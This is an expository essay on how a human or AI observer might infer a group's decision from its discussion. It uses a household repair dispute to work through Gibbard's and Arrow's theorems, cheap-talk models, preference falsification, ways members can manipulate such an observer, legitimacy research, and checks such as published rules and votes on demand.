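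Members can openly agree to give some people more influence on specified questions. This differs from an observer giving more weight to whoever talks most, since how much people talk is a poor sign of how much they know. Dev's knowledge of roofs would entitle him to more influence only over the estimate of what the leak will cost, not over how much a dry house matters compared with a garden.

How much someone talks is also not a reliable sign of how much they have at stake. A person who says little in a discussion about fixing a leak may be the one whose bed is under it. A small country may depend heavily on one export and still be unable to hold out against larger countries in a dispute about it.

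## Honest speech when words count as votes

Some members say too little for an observer to know what they want. Others may say things they don't believe once they know their words will decide the matter. Ana can get her shed by misrepresenting her views, even if the observer understands every remark.

### Ana and the permit

Suppose the observer first uses the grounded rule to drop any option that a standing objection defeats, then picks the remaining option with the most supporters. Eli has said that the house can't get a permit this year. Ana knows he is right, but she would rather keep a flat-packed shed in the hall until next year than pay for a roof. So she falsely announces that the council has just changed the rule, and nobody checks.

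| | Ana says nothing about the permit | Ana says the rule has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Objections still standing | Eli's to the shed, Ben's to the garden | Ben's to the garden |
| Options left | Roof | Shed and roof |
| Supporters | No need to count | Shed 3, roof 1 |
| Decision | Roof | Shed |

Ana is honest about wanting the shed, so an observer who got better at inferring preferences would still buy it. But Ben and Chloe wanted a shed they could use this year, so the observer has counted their support for something they didn't ask for. Under this rule, Ana's lie works if nobody answers it, even if it convinces no one.

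If Dev rings the council and reports back, Eli's objection stands again and the house repairs the roof, just as it would have if Ana had kept quiet. Trying doesn't make the decision any worse for her, but she may lose some of her housemates' trust.

### Remarks as moves in a game

One might hope to fix this by finding a better rule for reading discussions. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that no rule can remove the problem entirely. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, started from what he called a game form, which is any scheme that makes an outcome depend on what individuals do. If member *i* can choose from a set of strategies *S*ᵢ, and *X* is the set of possible outcomes, a game form is a function

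g: S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ → X

A strategy can be a whole plan, such as "praise the shed, and if Eli mentions the permit, say that the rule has changed". The function *g* then stands for everything the observer does with the resulting discussion. If the observer asks the group to confirm the reading, a member's strategy also includes whether to object or stay quiet.

Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, formally defines two more terms that the theorem needs. A strategy is dominant for a member if it gives them a result at least as good as any other strategy would, whatever the others do. A member is a dictator if, for every possible outcome, they have a strategy that produces it whatever the others do. Gibbard's theorem is that if a game form with at least three possible outcomes gives every member a dominant strategy for every ranking they might have, then it has a dictator. So if an observer's procedure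 can yield at least three outcomes and has no dictator, some member with some preferences has no dominant strategy.

Suppose one member, Fay, ranks the garden first, the roof second and the shed last. The observer picks the option with the most supporters and settles ties in favour of the shed because somebody mentioned it first. If three of the others speak for the shed and three for the roof, Fay should speak for the roof, but if three speak for the shed and three for the garden, she should speak for the garden. Her best choice depends on what she expects the others to say.

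Abolishing ballots therefore does not avoid the problem. A ballot is one kind of strategy, a written statement of preferences, and Gibbard's result about voting follows from his result about game forms in general. Replacing ballots with discussion gives members many more strategies to choose from. Discounting Ana's enthusiasm because she is probably exaggerating does not help either, since the discount becomes part of *g* and Ana can allow for it.

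Discussion also makes honesty harder to define. A game form doesn't specify which strategy is honest, so someone has to specify that separately for each possible ranking. A voter who prefers the garden to the roof but writes "shed, roof, garden" has misstated their preferences. But if Ana points out that most of the housemates cycle and leaves out that two of them keep their bicycles at work, she has said nothing false.

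When there are only two possible outcomes, the theorem allows a procedure that gives everyone a dominant strategy. If the housemates have narrowed the choice to the shed and the roof and the observer follows the majority, nobody gains by speaking for the option they like less. But a dominant strategy needn't be truthful. If the observer weighs how strongly people feel, everyone's best strategy is to exaggerate how much they care.

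### Leaving the choice partly to chance

Gibbard's first theorem covers procedures that don't involve chance. A language model may read the same chat differently on different runs, as GPT-5 sometimes did with the restaurant discussions, so its operators might hope the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, studied procedures that turn members' rankings into a probability for each option. He proved that if nobody can ever gain by misstating a ranking, the procedure must be a random mixture of schemes, each of which is either "unilateral" or "duple". Only one member can affect the result of a unilateral scheme, while a duple scheme restricts the result to two options fixed in advance.

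He gave examples, which he called unattractive. A group can put all the ballots in a hat, draw one and carry out its first choice. Or it can draw two options from the hat and hold a majority vote between them. In the housemates' full rankings, if the shed is permitted and Gus agrees with Fay, a majority prefers the roof to either alternative. If the group drew a ballot, the roof would have a chance of only two in seven, the same as the garden, while the shed would have three in seven. If it drew two options, the roof would have a chance of two in three, since it would win any vote it was in.

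An observer could copy the first scheme by choosing one housemate at random and reading only that person's remarks. Everyone would then have good reason to speak plainly about their first choice, but the observer would ignore the other six housemates. Gibbard also showed that, with three or more options, only a lottery over dictators remains if the procedure must never pick an option that everyone ranks below some other option.

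These results cover ranked ballots, so they don't apply directly to talk. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extends the analysis to game forms in which each player has finitely many strategies, which includes a discussion with a length limit. Randomness in the observer's reading may make it harder for Ana to predict the effect of a remark, but it doesn't make honesty her best policy.

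### What an observer gains by using intensity and reasons

Gibbard used Arrow's theorem to prove his own 1973 theorem. He supposed that everyone had a dominant strategy and used it. To compare two options, he imagined every member moving those two to the top of their ranking, and looked at which one the procedure chose. Together, these comparisons form a group ranking that meets all of Arrow's conditions except the ban on dictators. Arrow had shown that no rule can meet all of the conditions, so there must be a dictator.

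The table lists Arrow's five conditions, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). With more than two options, any rule that turns members' rankings into a group ranking violates at least one of these conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | What an observer might do instead | The price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule handles any combination of rankings | Rely on discussion to bring the rankings into line | No answer if the rankings stay out of line |
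| Social ordering | The group's ranking never runs in a circle | Treat options as tied when members disagree | Some members, or all of them, get a veto |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group | Reject options that lose the argument | The group may lose something everyone wants |
| Nondictatorship | No member's preferences always prevail | Defer to one member | The others count only when that member is indifferent |
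| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two | Use strength of feeling, or positions in the full ranking | Exaggeration pays |

Reasons help with the first condition if discussion leads people to place the options along one line, such as from cheap to expensive, and to like an option less the further it is from their favourite. A majority's preferences then can't run in a circle, provided the number of members is odd. The encyclopedia cites a 2013 study of Deliberative Polls by List, Luskin and colleagues as evidence that discussion sometimes moves people in this direction. The housemates' discussion hasn't done so, because three options fit on one line only if at least one of them is nobody's last choice, and in the full rankings Ana puts the garden last, Chloe the roof and Eli the shed.

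An observer can also use reasons to overrule preferences, in which case the third condition no longer holds. The recursive rule did this when it gave the lowest possible rating to a shed that all seven housemates wanted.

Arrow allowed members to submit only rankings, not how strongly they preferred each option, because he thought adding up different people's strengths of preference made no sense. Suppose the housemates instead grade each option as excellent, good, acceptable or poor, and the observer ranks the options by their middle grade. With seven people, this rule meets all five conditions if they are restated in terms of grades. It fails Arrow's original independence condition, because two groups whose members rank the shed and the roof identically can end up with different choices. Arrow came round to grading late in life, and said in a 2012 interview that it "changes the nature of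 voting".

For this to work, people must mean roughly the same thing by the same words. If Fay says "nice" where Ana would say "fantastic", the observer can't compare their words. When people's standards may differ widely, grades give no more information than rankings, and a result close to Arrow's impossibility theorem applies again. Amartya Sen found that putting numbers on the strength of preferences doesn't help either, unless one person's numbers can be compared with another's. An observer who reads intensity from a chat has to assume that such comparisons are possible.

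Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, argues that the independence condition is too strong and that the impossibility disappears under a suitably modified version. But a method that avoids Arrow's impossibility may still fall under Gibbard's theorem, because a grade, a tone of voice or a reason is still a strategy that members can choose for its effect.

### How much unverifiable talk can convey

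People's words can carry some information even when they have reason to distort the truth. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an economic model in which a sender knows something and a receiver has to act on it. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, stresses that neither side's payoff depends on the message itself. Lying therefore carries no direct penalty, and the receiver can't check whether the message is true.

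Suppose only Dev has been in the attic and knows the right amount to spend on the leak. To the others, it could be anything from 0 to 1,000 euros, with every amount equally likely. They want to spend exactly the right amount, but Dev wants to spend 100 euros more. If they believed whatever figure he gave, he would add 100 euros to the right amount. They would expect this and subtract 100, so he would add 200, and so on, which means no precise figure could be credible.

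He can still credibly say whether the damage is small or large. Let *x* be the amount at which he switches from one word to the other. On hearing "small", the others spend the average of the amounts below *x*, which is *x*/2. On hearing "large", they spend (*x* + 1,000)/2. Dev has no reason to cheat if, at the boundary, the amount he wants lies exactly halfway between the two:

x + 100 = ½ × [x/2 + (x + 1,000)/2], so x = 300

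The others therefore spend 150 euros if he says "small" and 650 if he says "large". If the repair is worth exactly 300 euros, he would like to spend 400, and either word leads to an amount 250 euros away from that.

Crawford and Sobel proved that in such situations the sender always reveals only which interval the truth lies in. The closer the two sides' interests, the more the sender can convey in the best equilibrium. If Dev wanted only 20 euros extra, he could credibly distinguish up to five levels of damage. If he wanted 250 extra, his words would convey nothing. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in part of the original proof, but the theorem stands.

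Unlike the model, the housemates' discussion has several speakers who can contradict one another, and their decision may be more complex than choosing an amount. In *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, Aybas and Callander (2024) analysed an expert's advice when there are many possible actions and much is unknown. They found an equilibrium in which the outcome is exactly what the expert would have chosen if free to decide alone. If Dev were the only one who understood roofs, the others might follow his advice even though they knew he had slanted it, because they could do no better without him.

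### Choosing how much to tell an AI

The others could have checked Ana's claim about the permit. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theoretical work on direct communication into models where people can withhold information but not lie, and models in the tradition of Crawford and Sobel. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, published in December 2025, uses a game of the first kind. Two people, Alice and Bob, each have an AI representative and decide how much to tell it about themselves.

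Each person's preference is a point on a line, for example from a quiet weekend to a sociable one. The AI starts with a guess, μ, based on what people in general like. If a member with preference θ reveals a share α of the relevant information, the representative puts forward, on average,

λ(α) × θ + [1 − λ(α)] × μ

where the weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the member reveals more. The group's decision is the average of what the two representatives put forward. Each member wants to keep two things small: the squared distance between the decision and their own preference, and the cost of communicating. That cost covers effort and could include worries about privacy. It rises ever more steeply and becomes infinite at full disclosure.

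Nobody reveals everything in equilibrium, where neither person can do better by changing only their own disclosure. Someone whose tastes are close to the AI's guess reveals nothing. Otherwise, what they reveal depends on whether Alice and Bob differ from the guess in the same direction.

The table applies the cost formula from the researchers' simulations. The AI's guess is 0, and Alice's preference is always 3.

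| Bob's preference | Alice reveals | Bob reveals | Decision | Decision if both spoke fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 89% | 89% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 67% | 67% | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 81% | 0% | 1.22 | 1.75 |

When Alice and Bob want opposite things, each reveals a lot to keep the other from moving the decision away from what they want, and the result is the same as if they had told their representatives everything. When they want exactly the same thing, each leaves the explaining to the other, and the group ends up with 2 although both want 3.

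Bob benefits most from holding back in the last row. He saves effort, and the decision lands closer to what he wants than it would with full disclosure, because the AI has a mistaken picture of him and an incomplete picture of Alice. An observer who fills gaps with assumptions about ordinary people therefore favours members who fit those assumptions, and gives them a reason to say little.

Compared with direct participation, using representatives never reduces the two members' combined distance from the decision, but it can still be worthwhile if taking part in person is burdensome enough. The researchers did not test any of this on people. They also assumed that revealing more makes the AI more accurate, but people can be poor at explaining what they want. In an experiment reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), as few as two of a person's choices predicted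 their preferences as well as a prompt they had written.

If Alice and Bob could lie, averaging would give them a reason to exaggerate. Say Alice wants an evening that is 80 per cent quiet and Bob wants one that is 30 per cent quiet. If both are honest, the average is 55. Alice gains by saying 100, and Bob's best answer is 0, so they end up at 50 and the observer learns only which of them wants more quiet. With three or more people, the observer can remove this incentive by taking the middle figure instead of the average. If the members want to spend 100, 300 and 900 euros, the third gains nothing by asking for 1,000, since the middle figure stays at 300. This works when the options lie along a line and everybody prefers options closer to their own favourite, so it doesn't help a group choose between a shed, a roof and a garden.

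### Saying what the others want to hear

Ana lies to change the decision, but other people misstate their preferences to avoid trouble, even when this makes the decision worse for them. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes definitions of a public preference, which a person conveys to others, and a private preference, which they would express without social pressure. Someone falsifies a preference by choosing a public one that differs from the private one.

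*Private and Public Preferences* (Kuran, 2008) uses the example of a person who joins a riot against the government. Joining shows that the person would rather riot than not, but not that they want a different government, since they may be afraid of what the rioters would do to anyone who stayed at home. Similarly, when Fay praises the shed, the observer learns only that she would rather praise it than not.

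In Kuran's account, a person deciding what to say weighs what they would like the group to choose, the satisfaction of speaking their mind, and how others will treat them for what they say. The first consideration matters less in a large group because one remark among 700 will hardly alter the decision, but the speaker's neighbours can treat them just as badly for it.

Falsification can also spread. Suppose four of the seven housemates privately prefer the roof. Dev will say so whatever happens, Eli will say so if one other person has, Fay if two have, and Gus if three have. Dev speaks, the other three follow, and the observer hears a majority for the roof. If Eli were slightly more timid and also waited for two others, the observer would hear only Dev complaining about the roof while the others seem happy with a shed, even though all seven have the same private preferences as before.

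### Repeating, exaggerating and flooding

If the observer counts remarks, a member can gain influence by repeating a point, without lying about facts or hiding a preference. For example, Ana can mention the shed six times. Counting each person once removes the advantage of repetition.

Exaggeration is harder to stop if the observer wants to know how much people care. In the earlier basketball example, three fans mildly favoured team A, two were certain of team B, and the formula gave B with a score of 0.2. If one of the three pretends to be certain, the score falls to 0, a toss-up. If two pretend, it falls to −0.2 and team A wins. Once all five sound certain, the formula gives the same result as a majority vote, because it has lost the information about intensity that was supposed to make it better than one. Housemates who want a shed have a reason to exaggerate like this, unlike fans who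 want a correct forecast.

If the observer lets a single unanswered objection defeat an option, a participant can often block one by flooding the discussion with objections. Suppose the others can answer each objection to the roof nine times out of ten. If Ana raises one objection, the roof has a 90 per cent chance of surviving. If she raises ten, its chance falls to 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. She could have a language model write all ten in seconds, but someone else has to check whether each is true.

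An observer who scores each option by the percentage of arguments about it that are in favour is just as easy to manipulate. A single argument against the roof, even a weak one, would cut its earlier score from 100 per cent to 50, below the shed's 67.

Resnick's chair can ignore a hundred repetitions of an answered objection, but if people raise a hundred new objections, the chair has to judge each one before setting it aside.

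### How much manipulation to expect

Gibbard's theorem shows that somebody could gain by speaking strategically in some situation, but not that people will often do so. Vlek lists ignorance, integrity and stupidity as reasons they might not, and quotes the comment that this ignorance and stupidity are "just the ordinary conditions of human existence".

Ignorance can make manipulation backfire. Suppose the observer infers everyone's ranking from the discussion and scores the options with a form of Borda counting, giving two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. In the full rankings used earlier, with Gus agreeing with Fay, Ana and Ben both honestly rank the shed first and the roof second. They can try to help the shed by criticizing the roof and pretending to prefer the garden to it.

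| | Shed | Roof | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Ana runs down the roof | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Ana and Ben both do | 7 | 6 | 8 |

Acting alone, Ana turns a defeat into a three-way tie. If Ben does the same, the house gets a garden, which both of them like least.

To manipulate an observer, a member also needs to know how the observer reads the discussion. A new chair is hard to predict, but members who have sat through fifty meetings with the same chair will know which phrases sway them. A program may be easier to study. If the housemates know which model reads their chat, Ana can paste the conversation into a copy, try out several remarks and post the one that works best. Keeping the program's instructions secret would make this harder, but honest members would then know less about how the program treats their words.

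Open discussion guards against lying better than a ballot does because people can challenge what they hear. One call to the council would disprove Ana's claim about the permit, and a reputation for lying is damaging among people who share a kitchen. Many people also dislike lying. In an experiment on expert advice, Chung and Harbaugh found that most subjects were somewhat averse to it. Making the experts' incentives known could improve communication, but it didn't guarantee unbiased advice. The housemates already know that Ana wants a shed, so they have reason to doubt what she says about the permit. Challenges work much less well against exaggerated feelings, because nobody can call the council to find out whether Ana would really be miserable without a shed.

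Voters misrepresent their views too, and Gibbard's theorem applies to them just as much. When critics pointed out that Borda's method rewards people for ranking a strong rival to their favourite last, he is said to have replied that he had intended it for honest people. Ana could also tell her lie before a vote, but its effect would be limited because she would have only one ballot, however often or warmly she spoke, and would have to persuade other people to win. Ben could vote for the roof without voicing his doubts about the permit. Under the observer's two-step rule, his silence would let Ana's claim stand, and his earlier praise of the shed would still count in its favour.

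## Trust in the observer, checks on it and acceptance of the outcome

Observers can slant a decision just as members can. Suppose the housemates ask Chloe to follow the discussion and place the order. She wants the shed for her bicycle, so when she announces that the house has chosen it, Dev can't tell whether she was following the discussion or her own preference. A program would have no personal interest in the shed, but Dev would still need a reason to let it spend his money.

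### What gives an observer authority

Chairs usually get their authority from their office, and Quaker clerks get theirs from the members who chose them. A program has only the authority that people give it, however well it reads a discussion. Revel and Pénigaud argue that even someone with better judgement than everybody else needs authorisation from the people they decide for, and that this authorisation must be conditional. Before the housemates authorise the observer, they need reason to believe that it is competent, impartial, open to correction and not controlled by any one person.

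A group can easily overestimate its observer's competence. Being right about ten uncontroversial purchases is very little evidence of competence, because most of an observer's mistakes will come in close decisions.

It is hard to judge whether a program is impartial. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that developers' training choices give language models different moral leanings, which users don't get to see. In one experiment, four models had to decide whether to sacrifice one person to save five. When this meant pushing someone off a bridge or giving up a patient, three models were quite willing, but Claude was very hesitant. The housemates would face a much milder version of this choice if three wanted a shed and the leak was soaking one person's bed.

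Even an impartial program can be under someone's control. If Ana sets it up, she can tell it to treat silence as consent. That instruction doesn't mention the shed, but the program would then count Gus as in favour of whatever it proposed. The housemates could read the instructions in a minute and object. Large public consultations are harder to supervise, and Weinberg (2026) argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI.

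Members can put up with some incompetence or bias in the observer if they can correct the results. This only helps with errors that somebody notices in time to fix.

### Reporting, proposing and binding

How much the housemates need to trust the observer depends on what they authorise it to do. An observer authorised to report can tell them that three people spoke for the shed and that nobody has answered Eli's point about the permit. One authorised to propose can suggest repairing the roof and wait for objections. One authorised to bind the group can order the repair.

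The housemates can ignore a mistaken report, although it may still influence them. If Fay hears that the house favours the shed, she may stop talking about the garden. A proposal has more influence than a report because it sets what the group considers next, and it can become binding by default. Suppose the observer will order the shed on Friday evening unless someone objects. If Gus works nights all week and never sees the message, the observer has in effect decided for him.

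Members of the public seem to care whether AI advises or decides. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara surveyed 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan for *Democracy by algorithm* (2025). In both countries, people were more willing to accept AI that helped members of parliament decide than AI that decided in their place. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) found that 36.6 per cent of 1,103 participants in 69 countries agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. This sample wasn't representative, and people who think AI could decide better may still not want it to. Neither survey covered programs that read a group's own discussion.

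Revel and Pénigaud, who warn against making AI's readings binding, describe a possible tool, the AI Reflector, for reporting what a group thinks. Each person would write privately about an open question, and a language model would prompt them to reconsider, perhaps by offering facts or opposing arguments. A model would then summarise what everyone had written, including where they agreed and where they couldn't agree.

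Revel and Pénigaud think the tool could let people reject the way politicians had framed a question, which participants in citizens' assemblies have found hard to do. Nobody could dominate by talking the most. The tool could also include far more people than an assembly, where typically only 8 to 13 per cent of those invited accept. But participants would never meet, so unlike the members of an assembly, they would not form a group that takes responsibility for its conclusions. Revel and Pénigaud therefore want people to treat the summary as a compass. It gains democratic legitimacy only if people recognise their views in it and freely endorse it.

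### The case against binding power

Revel and Pénigaud reject the argument that, since a vote is also an imperfect picture of what people want, a sufficiently good AI system could fairly replace it. They compare this idea to Multivac, the computer in Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, which interviews one voter and then decides who will govern the country. Much of their reasoning also applies to human observers.

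One premise of the case is that nobody can verify a reading of the discussion by recounting, as anyone can with seven ballots. Revel and Pénigaud hold that the rules that give someone power must be evident to everyone, and that everyone must know they are evident to everyone. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2009) ruled similarly on computers that recorded votes in the 2005 federal election, holding that citizens without expert knowledge must be able to reliably check the essential steps of voting and of determining the result.

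A defender of observers can reply that a household buying a shed doesn't need the standards of a parliamentary election, and that even the court allows exceptions when other constitutional interests justify them. The observer can also keep the record so that others can read it. But a second reading only adds another interpretation, while a recount checks the result against marks the voters made themselves. Two careful readers may disagree about what Fay meant by "I suppose" and can settle it only by asking her, and asking everyone would amount to holding a vote.

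The case also assumes that members can't tell an observer's mistake from the observer's own preference. If Chloe wrongly announces that the house wants a shed, the others can't tell from the announcement whether she misheard Fay or heard what she hoped to hear.

Over many decisions, a pattern in Chloe's misreadings may reveal bias. Suppose the housemates discover ten independent misreadings, nine of which favoured what she wanted. If each had been equally likely to go either way, at least nine would have favoured her only about 1 per cent of the time. But few households make enough decisions to run this test. They can test a program more easily by giving it invented discussions in which both sides have equal support and seeing which side it favours.

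Revel and Pénigaud also object that language models can produce a plausible justification for almost any answer and can't take moral responsibility for it. They concede that people also make up reasons for what they have done, but a person can answer for a choice. The housemates could make whoever runs the program responsible for its decisions. That would give Dev someone to complain to, but he still wouldn't know whether a particular reading was a mistake or a bias.

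The remaining premise is that losing to an observer's interpretation differs from losing to a count. If Dev loses a vote by 4 to 3, he knows that his vote counted as much as anyone's and that he needs to persuade one more person. If he loses to an interpretation, he knows only what the observer believes about the others. Fay may even find that the observer has counted her among the winners. Revel and Pénigaud warn that anyone who claims to embody the people's will perfectly can silence opponents in the name of a will they supposedly share. Similarly, Dev sounds as if he is opposing his own house when he disagrees with "the house wants a shed", but not when he disagrees with "four of us voted for a shed".

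Some people find a vote count no easier to accept than an observer's decision. A participant interviewed by Fulay and colleagues said of a decision explained only by majority support, "That's not a reason". An observer could give the losing side a reason, such as that the house can't get a permit. Pritzlaff-Scheele cites reports of activists who strongly criticised their movements for switching from consensus to voting, even when a proposal needed nine tenths of the vote to pass. However, activists who decide by consensus can object before a decision stands, so their dislike of voting doesn't support using an observer whom nobody can overrule.

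Revel and Pénigaud also fear that people would stop questioning an AI system they considered more intelligent than themselves. Even if the housemates deferred to such a system on questions of fact, Fay would have little reason to defer to it about whether she wants a garden.

The three premises are a strong argument against a reading that nobody can challenge, but a weaker one against a reading that takes effect only after members have had a real chance to reject it.

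### Whether people accept the result

Pritzlaff-Scheele quotes a distinction between normative legitimacy, which depends on whether good reasons justify a procedure, and perceived legitimacy, which depends on whether most of the people concerned accept it. A procedure can have either kind without the other, and experiments can measure only perceived legitimacy.

Persson, Esaiasson and Gilljam (2012), in *The effects of direct voting and deliberation on legitimacy beliefs*, ran an experiment with 215 students in 12 high school classes in Gothenburg, Sweden. Each class received about 11 euros per student, which it could donate to charity or spend as it liked. The researchers randomly assigned three classes to each of four procedures. Either the class decided by secret ballot or the teacher decided, and half the classes under each method discussed the choice first, usually for about 20 minutes.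 Afterwards the students rated how fair the process had been, from 1 to 7.

| | With discussion | Without discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Students voted | 5.93 | 6.02 |
| Teacher decided | 4.80 | 3.64 |

Voting without discussion raised the average rating by 2.38 points compared with having the teacher decide without discussion. Having the teacher decide after a discussion raised it by 1.16 points. Adding a discussion before the vote made no significant difference. The benefit of discussion when the teacher decided was less certain than that of voting, because it fell just short of significance in one alternative analysis (p = 0.069).

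The students' sense of having influenced the decision explained much of the effect of voting, but their opinion of the decision itself didn't. Students who got what they wanted still rated the process 1.17 points fairer than those who didn't, with other factors held constant.

Half of these classes therefore had a decision made without a vote, but none had an observer in the sense used here. The researchers told students that the teacher could choose either option, whatever reasons the class gave. Five of the six teachers nevertheless chose what the majority wanted. A direct test would need another group of classes, in which the teacher had to work out from the discussion what the students wanted and then do it. Such a teacher might score higher than 4.80, because the students' words would count for more.

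Other results are mixed. In *How a direct vote and public deliberation contribute to the legitimacy* (2021), Šerek, Mužík and colleagues gave 220 people descriptions of imaginary decisions and found that both voting and public deliberation made a decision seem more legitimate. They note that earlier studies of voting had conflicting results. *Do Election Rules Affect Deliberation* (2013) reports an experiment in which groups that decided by pure consensus had less trust after deliberating than groups that used a form of representative democracy.

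People may also value influence mainly because it gets them what they want. In an experiment Engel describes, participants earned money from a tedious task and paid 30 per cent of it in tax to organisations on a list of ten. They could pay to replace a random choice of recipient with one they could influence, and they paid more when they would have more influence. But most of them believed, correctly, that other people would choose recipients they found acceptable. Engel concludes that they were trying to direct the money. If the housemates are like these participants, they may trust an observer while its decisions suit them and find that they object to the procedure when its decisions start going against them.

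Fulay and colleagues studied people who lose a vote. They randomly assigned 181 people in the United States to have the AI interview described earlier, explore a chart of the positions predicted from those interviews, do both, or do neither. The chart also let participants hear clips of people explaining their experiences. Everyone voted on three proposals about work, and each time the announced result went against them.

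Seeing the chart improved participants' understanding of how the group had reached the decision by 0.77 standard deviations and their trust in it by 0.71. It had a smaller and less certain effect on their willingness to comply (0.34, p = 0.06). The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but by itself had no significant effect on trust. Among people who had given an interview, the chart raised trust by only about 0.18. The researchers suggest that these people felt more invested and reacted more strongly to losing. When an observer reads a group's discussion, the members have also contributed their views, so 0.18 may be the better guide to how much a chart would raise their trust.

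This experiment didn't test a decision without a vote either, because everyone voted and the software presented the result as a majority decision. The researchers had made up the results and chosen which people appeared on the chart so that the crowd seemed to support those results. The chart therefore increased trust in decisions that no group had made. An observer could use a similar display to make a wrong reading more acceptable, so a group shouldn't take its members' satisfaction as evidence that the observer understood them.

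### What each check can catch

The housemates need checks that can expose a mistake even when the announcement sounds convincing.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Show members their inferred positions | A misread member who looks and replies | An unsuitable aggregation rule, members who don't look |
| Publish the reasoning | Overlooked remarks, false facts, an unsuitable rule | A plausible explanation that didn't produce the decision |
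| Use a fixed, published rule | Wrong sums, special treatment for one member | Errors in the information that goes into the rule |
| Ask a second observer | One observer's slips and quirks | Mistakes that both observers make |
| Allow time for objections | Anything a member notices and is willing to raise | Opposition from absent or timid members |
| Hold a vote on demand | A result that most members reject, for any reason | False beliefs that the voters share |

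Showing members the positions the observer has assigned to them lets them correct errors before it decides the outcome. If half of the misread members noticed and corrected the error, the observer in the earlier example of a 4 to 3 split would find the winner 78 per cent of the time instead of 67. Fulay and colleagues let participants dispute their predicted positions and showed them the parts of their interviews that others would see. Some people they interviewed still feared that AI would change their words, and one wanted to check its summaries against the transcripts.

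Members can also use corrections to exaggerate how strongly they feel.

Published reasoning lets the housemates challenge particular steps. If Chloe writes that she counted Fay as supporting the shed because of something Ben said, anyone can point out the mistake. A language model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Revel and Pénigaud consider asking a model to trace a group decision back to individual contributions, but think this would be precarious because models make things up and are sensitive to the wording of the request. The housemates can still check whether the remarks a model quotes exist and support its conclusion.

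Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, would replace the model's judgement with a rule that anyone can recalculate. Their rule doesn't decide anything for a group. It chooses which arguments people see before a binding vote, when there are too many to read. Each argument gets a score:

score = its own endorsements + α × endorsements of the arguments it supports + β × endorsements of the arguments it rebuts

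In one example, a city asks residents whether to extend its night buses. Twelve people endorse the argument that using the same buses at night adds little cost. This argument rebuts an objection, endorsed by 39 people, that the subsidy would compete with school repairs. With the weight β set at 0.5, the argument scores 12 + 0.5 × 39 = 31.5. Someone who disputes this score can claim that the endorsements are wrong, that the argument doesn't rebut the objection, or that the weight should be different. Each voter can also choose their own weights.

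Syed and colleagues require such a system to meet seven conditions:

- the same evidence and settings always give the same result
- an argument's score depends only on a small, specified set of other arguments
- who wrote an argument makes no difference
- the system doesn't interpret the text when choosing arguments
- anyone can reconstruct past results
- every score breaks down into parts that people can dispute
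- each user controls the settings

They treat these as conditions for using a system at all, so greater accuracy can't make up for failing to meet one. They compare an opaque system that works well to a vote count that is accurate but impossible to audit.

In about 17,000 simulated runs, the rule showed voters a range of reasons only 3 to 4 percentage points narrower than a benchmark that took into account what each argument was about. The researchers treat this gap as the most that any system could gain by being less transparent. However, the benchmark was computed with a shortcut that guarantees only about 63 per cent of the best possible coverage, so the true gap could be larger.

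The rule was also open to manipulation. When a quarter of the simulated voters flooded the system with similar arguments, the share of reasons that voters saw fell from 81 to 34 per cent. The share fell only to 44 per cent when links between arguments were given less weight unless many different people had made them.

An observer of an ordinary discussion can't meet the condition about not interpreting text, because it has to interpret what people say. It can still keep interpretation separate from the decision. Syed and colleagues would let software label an argument when someone submits it, provided that person can see and correct the label. Similarly, a program could draft an entry such as "Fay: garden first, roof second" and ask Fay to approve it, and a published rule could then combine the entries. But approving a full ranking is nearly the same as filling in a ballot.

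A second observer helps most when the two observers make different mistakes. Suppose each correctly identifies which of two options a group prefers 85 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree in about three quarters of cases and are right in 97 per cent of those. Now suppose each is still right 85 per cent of the time, but the discussion misleads both of them in 10 per cent of cases, perhaps because people who disagree say nothing. When they agree, they are then right only 89 per cent of the time.

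Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence. In another version of Engel's experiment, the choice was whether to divert a trolley from five people towards one. All four models agreed with one another and were more willing to divert it than the human participants were. A housemate with different friends and a different favourite might be a better second observer than another program.

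A period for objections can catch errors of any kind, but it relies on people speaking up, which many find hard in groups that avoid votes. It works better if members can object privately and if someone other than the observer judges the objections. Otherwise Chloe could dismiss Dev's complaint about her own reading. Pickering and colleagues cite British research by Horvath and others in which people were more supportive of public services that used AI if there was an accessible way to appeal.

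A vote on demand doesn't require anyone to prove that the observer was wrong. Dev can say he doubts the result and would like the house to vote. But a vote can't correct a false belief that the others share, such as Ana's story about the permit, or add an option that nobody has mentioned.

### Why an unused vote matters

The right to demand a vote can restrain an observer, as it does the chair of a meeting, even if nobody exercises it. If any housemate can ask for a vote, Chloe has a reason to announce the option she thinks would win a vote, whatever she wants herself.

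When members have no way to overturn the observer's reading of the discussion, they may keep quiet because objecting is pointless. If one private message would trigger a secret ballot, their silence is better evidence that they can live with the decision, though not that they prefer it.

How much the right is worth depends on how easily members can use it. Let *q* be the chance that a vote would change the result, *b* what the change would be worth to a member, and *c* the cost of asking, including the time it takes and any bad feeling. Asking makes sense for that member if

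q × b > c

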